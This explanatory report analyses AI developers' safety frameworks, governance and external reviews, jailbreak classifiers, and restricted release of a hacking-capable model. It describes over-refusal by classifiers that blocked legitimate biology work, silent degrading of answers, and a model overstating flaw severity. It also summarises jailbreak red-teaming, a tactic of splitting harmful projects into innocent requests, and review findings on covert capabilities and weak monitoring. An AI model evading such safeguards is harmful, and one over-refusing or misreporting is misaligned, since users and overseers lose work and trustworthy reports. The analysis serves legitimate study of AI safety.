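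Anthropic can also pause in cases the appendix does not cover. Version 3.1, from April 2026, made this explicit and added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The company called this a clarification, since version 3.0 had not forbidden such a pause. Anthropic used this freedom for the November 2026 delay that Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Amodei went further in his essay that month, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But both the pause and the promise depend on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, which the 2023 policy was supposed to constrain.

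Anthropic rewrote its policy because it fears that one developer will pause while others carry on without strong protections, leaving the least careful companies to set the pace. It writes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. That sentence was still in the policy in December, after Anthropic had announced its six-week delay. Rivals' behaviour during the delay may provide some early evidence of whether Anthropic's fear is justified, although the delay is far shorter than the pauses Karnofsky had in mind.

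### OpenAI's four conditions

Unlike Anthropic's appendix, which lists situations in which Anthropic must be stricter, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 describes one in which OpenAI may be less strict. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only on four conditions.

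The lab must first rigorously confirm that the rival's model has changed the risk landscape. It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards and find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

The last condition is weaker than it sounds because the least careful rival sets the minimum. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, so a model that refused one dangerous task in ten would still be more protective. If the rival later improved, OpenAI would presumably have to improve too, which is an advantage over a one-time decision to relax.

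Most of the protection therefore has to come from the third condition. OpenAI itself judges whether it meets this condition. The condition tests marginal risk, so several companies could each meet it while the total risk kept growing. The first condition is also hard to meet if OpenAI takes it seriously, because outsiders disagree even about open models, and a rival's private model is much harder to examine.

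The requirement to announce any change may be the most useful part of the clause. OpenAI would break its own framework if it relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival without saying so, and an announcement would let outsiders check whether the rival's model was as dangerous as OpenAI believed. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models before publishing it, but did not invoke the clause. It had judged that gpt-oss fell short of High capability even after hostile fine-tuning, so the safeguards for High models did not apply.

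### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind treats some protections as worthwhile mainly if everyone adopts them. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented these as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The reasoning behind Anthropic's version 3.0, published a year later, is similar. But Google DeepMind did not say how many organisations would have to adopt similar protocols, or commit to announcing that it was holding back because others had not.

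Meta built the comparison into its thresholds. Under its Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, Meta must stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack if the company cannot reduce the danger. An attack that people could already carry out with other tools does not meet this test, so a rival's dangerous release can make Meta's next model look safer. Because Meta never has to invoke an exception, the effect of rivals is harder to see than under OpenAI's clause.

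xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 has no explicit clause about rivals. The company set itself numerical limits instead. For example, its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. A fixed limit has the advantage that a competitor's behaviour cannot change it, but xAI chose the requests as well as the limit.

Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version compared.

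| Developer | Version | What rivals' conduct can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | It must delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals are careful and it has not matched them | Neither duty applies when a careless rival is close |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | It must meet four conditions, including a public announcement |
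| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | It may not adopt its own protocols if others do not adopt similar ones | It set no test for when this applies |
| Meta | February 2025 | A danger may fall below its highest threshold if other tools already create it | It must stop development if a unique catastrophic danger remains |
| xAI | August 2025 | Nothing explicit | It set fixed numerical limits |

A competitor clause is a poor measure of how careful a company is. Of the five companies, only xAI has a policy that doesn't explicitly mention rivals, yet it did worst in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic had some of the industry's strictest biological safeguards even though its earlier policy included an exception for rivals. A clause does affect how easily outsiders can tell that competition has changed a decision. OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safety requirements but requires it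 to do so publicly. Google DeepMind's and Meta's wording makes such changes difficult to detect.

### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the rewrite to TIME in February 2026. He argued that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models, and that promises to act alone no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Karnofsky goes further in defending the new policy, which he thinks will reduce risk more than the old one did. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". In his view, a burdensome rule that achieves little makes employees resent safety work and tempts them to satisfy the rule's wording while ignoring its purpose. He thinks the best targets are difficult but possible, just as he would run a five-kilometre race faster trying to beat his personal best than trying to set a world record.

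The experience with level 3 gives his argument some support. Its jailbreak protections were achievable, and many teams worked towards them. He thought the requirements for the next levels were so daunting that Anthropic could only make desperate bets, or improve its security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Anthropic's success in meeting its jailbreak-finding goal in October also fits his argument, but it is limited evidence because it is a single case and the company was already moderately confident of achieving that goal.

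Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic revised its old promise instead of keeping it and invoking the exception when necessary. He expected invoking the exception to alarm nobody and to teach other companies that they could drop a safety commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He thought a planned revision set a better example. He also didn't want staff working from two incompatible plans, one based on achievable goals and the other on whatever would make the risk very low.

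Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, cautiously accept part of this. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. They value the roadmap and the risk reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but point out that both still rely largely on self-reporting. They think whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies respond.

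Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of breaking its commitments. His complaint is strongest on trust. People judged Anthropic partly by its promise not to go ahead unless it could do so safely, and some chose to work there or defended the company because of it. Such a promise is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so is hard. If Anthropic can replace the promise as that point approaches, people have less reason to believe its later promises, including those in version 3.

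Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Anthropic's own account supports Mowshowitz more than Karnofsky's does. In the introduction to the current policy, Anthropic writes that the previous one committed it to reducing absolute risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. The previous policy did contain the exception, but Anthropic did not describe it as central.

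The timing can support either side. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. When he published his defence a year later, he reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the old policy's most demanding thresholds within two years, including one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met its new threshold for such an acceleration. The definitions differ, so this does not prove that the old policy would have forced a pause in November. But Anthropic removed the obligation shortly before it might have applied, as one would expect if Mowshowitz is right. Karnofsky can answer that this is why the revision was urgent, since a change made at the last moment would have looked much worse.

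Another criticism came from a commenter on Karnofsky's post, who had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments but was more saddened that Karnofsky seemed to be avoiding responsibility for the state of regulation. Karnofsky treats the lack of political will as a fact that Anthropic has to work around. He hopes regulators will learn from the new policy that companies cannot keep the risk low alone. Regulators might also conclude that the industry's recommendations are insincere, and he admits that the policy's effect on them is unclear.

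Version 3 is more honest, because it no longer implies a pause that Anthropic's leaders did not intend to carry out. But outsiders now have fewer opportunities to say that Anthropic has plainly broken a rule. How much this matters depends on whether anyone inside or outside the company can stop a bad decision.

### Who decides and who checks

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft each risk report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with any plans that depend on it. They must promptly send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they don't normally need approval from either. OpenAI's top management also makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body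 must accept the safety argument before the general release of any model that has reached a critical capability level.

Employees provide another check. At least 200 people at Anthropic must receive the unredacted risk report. All staff with regular clearance received it until July 2026, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board gets quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether it made good decisions. All these checks hold Anthropic only to the current version of the policy, which the board can change after consulting the trust.

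Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also had the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see an almost complete report and have 30 days to comment. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish criticism that does not reveal confidential information. They receive the report at about the same time as the board, usually after management has decided, so they cannot block a release, though they can embarrass the company. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board sees the report.

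Karnofsky thinks the mandatory threshold should ideally have been lower, but says Anthropic was wary of giving outsiders so much influence before it had experience with the process. If a reviewer were unreasonable, the company would struggle to defend itself publicly without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

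Without waiting for the threshold, Anthropic let METR review parts of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. One of its main claims was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In a review published in October, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken as models improve. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

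A second review dealt with the threshold on which Anthropic's competitor commitments depend. In August Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not. Because the estimate was so close to the threshold, small choices about how to measure progress could determine whether the strictest parts of the policy applied.

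METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its conclusions about the risk freely.

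## How do safeguards make a dual-use model fit to release?

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow a company to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are good enough. Safeguarding a dual-use model is hard because the safeguards must stop a few attackers without turning away the many more people who ask similar questions for legitimate reasons.

### The path of a request

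If someone asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, how to grow a dangerous virus, the model itself may refuse because Anthropic trained it to. Trained refusals are meant to stop people who ask openly, and they do this well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, tested without classifiers, gave a harmless response to 97% of clearly harmful requests and refused only 0.03% of sensitive but legitimate ones.

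Disguising a harmful request makes it more likely to get past the model's training, and the misuse classifier is meant to catch such requests. Because the classifier is a separate system, a disguise that works on the model may not work on the classifier. Fable 5's cyber classifier has two stages. First, all traffic is screened by a probe, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the model computes while processing text. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two results.

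The system can then block the request or pass it to a weaker model. When Fable 5 launched, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests in Anthropic's own apps, and the user saw a notice. Companies that built Fable 5 into their own software got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback.

An attacker can also split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. To catch this, Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days and looks for patterns across many requests. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a person reads it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic allows but monitors a middle category of cyber requests.

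Finally, staff can investigate and ban suspicious accounts. A banned attacker may open another account, but an investigation can also reveal a jailbreak the company didn't know about, which it can then retrain its classifiers to block. Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can notice them before anyone uses them widely.

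Monitoring also has drawbacks for honest customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed the 30-day rule among the few reasons not to use what he considered the best model available. Anthropic is now preparing a version in which automated monitoring runs on data that stays on the customer's systems.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers method is named after the written rules, or constitution, it starts from. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of these rules for chemical weapons. They allow a model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone purify restricted chemicals. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones, because without the permitted topics the classifier learns to block anything that mentions chemistry.

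A language model without trained refusals then writes thousands of requests and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or disguise them with known jailbreak techniques, and a model generates new attacks. Anthropic adds a large collection of harmless conversations and trains smaller language models to distinguish allowed content from forbidden content.

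The original system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because one high estimate permanently stops an answer, the training has to account for the highest estimate so far, m, as well as the estimate at the current token, s. It adjusts the classifier according to (1 − ω)s + ωm, where the weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Starting with s keeps the training stable, and the gradual move to m teaches the classifier not to raise a false alarm at any point in a harmless answer.

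### Testing them

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded model. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part, spending more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

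A later version, trained to block chemical-weapons material, was practical. It stopped over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model's trained refusals alone stopped 14%. It increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. However, people had not spent thousands of hours attacking this version, so the best evidence of robustness comes from a different system than the low refusal rate does.

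Further testing found weaknesses in the original design, which judged requests and answers separately and so could miss harm apparent only from reading the two together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer in the context of the request. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that used less, and later made that stage a probe. A probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses calculations the main model has already done. In their example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

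The table compares the four systems tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts by human testers | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
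| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the safeguards need less computation. The last system also had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks, and nobody found a universal one in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But that rate is based on a single serious jailbreak, which is too little evidence to show that the system is more robust than the other three, and the systems guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues also compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, although their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. By that comparison, most of the drop in refusals came before the new design.

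The tests also show that a jailbreak can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only somewhat reassuring, because the large difference between the two jailbreaks suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

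OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first stage in biology, which uses little compute, checks only whether a conversation is about biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of harm and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. With OpenAI's approach, a virologist's routine work goes to the second classifier, which uses more compute but doesn't block the virologist unless the second classifier also flags the work. An attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology to avoid the second check. Google has worked on probes for its own models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes screened the traffic before a language model checked it. This combination kept most of the language model's accuracy and used little more compute than the probes alone. The companies are converging on similar designs, but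 these descriptions don't show whose is hardest to beat.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for cyber security, biology and chemistry, distillation, and some kinds of AI development. It released Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted users. Anthropic therefore didn't have to train a weaker model for everyone else, and it can change what it blocks without retraining the underlying model. At launch, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no fallback, and users in those sessions got essentially the same performance as from Mythos 5.

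But the dangerous abilities are still there if the classifiers fail. On ExploitBench, the test of exploiting flaws in Chrome, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts by Fable 5, after 27 turns on average, though nobody was trying to evade them. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tried to get several models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

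Human attackers had mixed results. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two jailbreaks that each worked on one simple task, but no universal one. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards instead of Fable 5, and they could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the real safeguards and got answers to individual hacking questions within a few hours. About two days later, it could sometimes get Fable 5 through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. The institute warned that this was an interim result and not a measure of how Fable 5 compares with other models. Still, a small group of experts made more progress in days than a large crowd did in about 1,000 hours, which suggests that the competition alone makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

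When the classifiers do work, the fallback to Opus 4.8 limits how much help an attacker gets. Opus 4.8 produced working exploits for known Firefox flaws in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore goes too far in reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The attacker still gets about as much help as Opus 4.8 would have given anyway, so the fallback is a safeguard against marginal risk and is only as safe as Opus 4.8.

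### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when malicious requests are rare. If a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will flag 99 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones.

The classifier catches 99 malicious requests and misses one. It also flags 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or about 5,000, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Catching the missed request would add one true alarm, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about 2,500 false ones. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier would raise about 500 false alarms, five for each real one.

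Looking at accounts instead of single requests helps less than it would if false alarms were random. In that case, an honest user who sent 20 requests would have only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of triggering three or more, so an account with many alarms would deserve attention. In practice, false alarms depend on the user's work. A virologist asks about viruses all day, and a security tester writes exploits for a living, so each may trigger the classifier repeatedly, just as an attacker would.

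Suppose specialists in biology and security send 20,000 of the million requests and receive 4,500 of the 5,000 false alarms. The classifier blocks 22.5% of their requests but only about 0.05% of everyone else's. The developer can truthfully report an overall false-positive rate of 0.5% even though the model is nearly unusable for some of the people who could do the most good with it.

Fable 5 had a similar problem at launch. Anthropic had been blocking a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but no longer trusted that to be enough against well-funded groups. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals reported that users found Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that can cause brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic,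 called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Many of these blocks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then reaches this harmless material instead of anything dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the government objected to a jailbreak in June, the company also added a classifier that flagged ordinary coding and debugging more often.

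In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% after rewriting the biology rules with expert advice and retraining the classifier. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model still wasn't usable for professional research or drug development, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. The company cites the blood-pressure drug captopril to show why these fields are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

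The timing supports Anthropic's claim that starting with a broad block let it release Fable 5 sooner, since the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The block disadvantaged specialists, but everyone else benefited from the earlier release. By September, Anthropic was also letting the public use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it will produce fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than the weaker Opus 5 does.

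Specialists whose requests are blocked may switch to a less restricted rival or an open-weight model. Falling back to a weaker model reduces the incentive to leave, because a weaker answer is usually better than none, but it does little for someone who needs the strongest model. When such users leave, the developer loses revenue and can no longer monitor what they do. Some developers try to keep them through vetted-user programmes, which involve checking who the user is instead of guessing their intent from the request.

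### The hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. Anthropic restricted the model's help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, to avoid helping other companies build powerful models that might lack strong safeguards. Anthropic notified users when its other classifiers intervened, but this one made Fable 5 less effective without notice, for example by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

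Software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage from the original system card and believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Silicon Canals reported that the restriction drew sharper criticism than the biology blocks. On June 11, two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that flagged requests visibly went to an Opus model, and it rewrote the system card to match.

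The one advantage of secrecy was that it made evasion harder. A rival who sees a block knows which requests to rephrase, while one who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task. But honest users could draw the same wrong conclusion. They could not report a false positive they didn't know about, and a researcher comparing models might unknowingly have tested a weakened one. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in hindering competitors, so it was more important for outsiders to see what it was restricting. The visible fallback keeps the restriction and removes most of these problems, so the change was an improvement even if it makes evasion somewhat easier.

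### How strong is strong enough?

A government or a company could require that a model have no known universal jailbreak, or no jailbreak at all. During the June dispute, Willison quoted an Axios report that listed the stricter requirement as one option for ending the standoff but also said that perfect resistance may be impossible.

The best system that Cunningham and colleagues tested had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a million attempts would find about five, and a popular model can easily face more than a million. This suggests that a rule against any jailbreak would prohibit the release of any model with dangerous abilities. Someone might reasonably want that, but they should argue for it openly.

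Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a biological weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would have about a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. Real steps are not independent, and a partial answer may be enough for someone with training, so the safeguards probably protect less than this figure suggests. But a novice who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one needs a method that works nearly every time.

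This reasoning is weaker for hacking. A single working exploit can let an attacker break into thousands of computers, so a narrow jailbreak that produces one may do serious damage. If a developer reports no universal jailbreaks, that is good evidence about the risk of biological misuse, but it leaves open whether a narrow jailbreak could enable a serious cyberattack.

Anthropic recommends in its Responsible Scaling Policy that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent". This standard is sensible because it covers how long a jailbreak lasts as well as whether one exists. The company also promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. This minimum is low because testers later found four universal jailbreaks against a system of that design, after an average of 27 hours of work.

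Since June, Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that companies and governments need a common way to discuss jailbreaks. The draft rates each one on four criteria: how far it takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A scale like this might have helped a few days after Fable 5's launch, when a security researcher claimed to have broken its safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The two sides disagreed about what counts as a jailbreak, so they could not yet discuss severity.

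The first criterion measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak's score will fall whenever a rival releases a model that can do the same thing without a jailbreak. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. But if developers used the criterion to decide whether a model is fit to release, it would let risk build up, as any marginal standard would.

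## When do developers delay a model or limit who gets it?

A developer that doubts its safeguards can hold a model back while it improves them, or give the model only to people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI did both in 2026, mostly because their newest models were very good at hacking.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without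 catching the problem. Anthropic did not yet have good enough safeguards, and it expected others to build similar models soon, perhaps without a commitment to deploying them safely.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners: three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to find flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, donated $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

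Anthropic would not release the model more widely until it had developed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to test them on a less capable Opus model.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than the programme's roughly 200 members.

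In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built the robust safeguards that a general release required. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public a week later. Anthropic both set this condition and judged when it was met, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards had improved quickly or the company had accepted weaker ones. The UK AI Security Institute's partial success against Fable 5 after about two days of testing somewhat supports the second explanation.

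### The argument for a head start

Anthropic is betting that defenders can fix many flaws before attackers get a model as good as Mythos. How much this head start helps depends on how long it lasts, how quickly defenders work, and what Anthropic does when it ends.

In this invented example, a new model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software. Trusted partners working alone fix 100 a month. If everyone has the model, defenders fix 300 a month, but attackers have it too. One flaw-month is one unfixed flaw that attackers with such a model can exploit for one month. If R flaws remain when attackers get the model, and defenders then fix r a month, the total exposure is R²/(2r) flaw-months.

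| Release plan | Flaws left when attackers get the model | Exposure in flaw-months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 1,000 | 1,667 |
| Six-month head start, then wide access | 400 | 267 |
| Six-month head start, but access stays narrow | 400 | 800 |
| One-month head start, then wide access | 900 | 1,350 |
| One-month head start, but access stays narrow | 900 | 4,050 |

Even a one-month head start helps here if the developer widens access as soon as attackers catch up. If access stays narrow, the restriction does more harm than good unless attackers need more than about four months to catch up. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months, so a developer that is slow to widen access could lose much of the benefit.

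In its June announcement, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could build complete exploits by itself. This did not strictly contradict the forecast, which was about many companies, but a defender who relied on it would have planned for too much time.

The example also leaves out the delay between the release of a fix and its installation. Attackers can use the published fix to build an exploit during that delay, as Epoch AI showed with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. A head start therefore gives much more protection to a web browser that updates itself than to a hospital device that nobody updates for years.

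### How many flaws defenders have fixed

Large companies that own their software have made good use of the model. Techzine reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. Anthropic noted in its first progress report that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual. The partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total, but some may still be unfixed.

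Progress in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has been much slower. Anthropic scans this software itself and hires outside security firms to check some of the findings. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws as of November 2, 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, some of which may be false positives. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws.

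On May 22, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, according to a post on the Openwall (2026) security mailing list. By November, the share of reported flaws that had been patched had doubled from about 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers fixed roughly 100 flaws a month over that period. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

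The security firm VulnCheck gets a lower figure from Anthropic's ledger, which lists each finding. In November it counted 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That is a fix rate of about 4%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in an earlier VulnCheck count, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421. Anthropic withholds most details until a disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference, but Garrity suspects that Anthropic used AI to compile the ledger and did not check it well enough.

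Garrity also found that Claude overstated how serious the flaws were. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In the widely used program curl, only one of five reported findings was a real vulnerability. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but maintainers still have to read every report to find the dangerous flaws. And because Anthropic holds so many unreported findings, others sometimes find the same flaws first. Maintainers had patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic told them.

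Anthropic acknowledges that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching. This weakens the case for secrecy in open-source software, because an extra month of restricted access yields only about 100 fixes. Wider access would not necessarily speed up the fixes, since maintainers' time would still be scarce. Organisations that patch their own code are in a better position. CyberScoop reported in June that users of Claude Security, a scanning product, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the public Opus 4.8 model. A weaker model used by people who can change the code may do more good than a stronger one whose reports go to overworked maintainers.

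### Trusted access for security work

Since October 2026, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for Mythos-class models through its Cyber Verification Program. The table summarises the current rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming that flaws are real | No default limit | Two days |
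| Red Team Access | Firms and in-house teams that attack systems with permission to test them | Authorised intrusion tests and exploit development | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Teams testing systems such as power grids or transfers between banks | High-risk tests and research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

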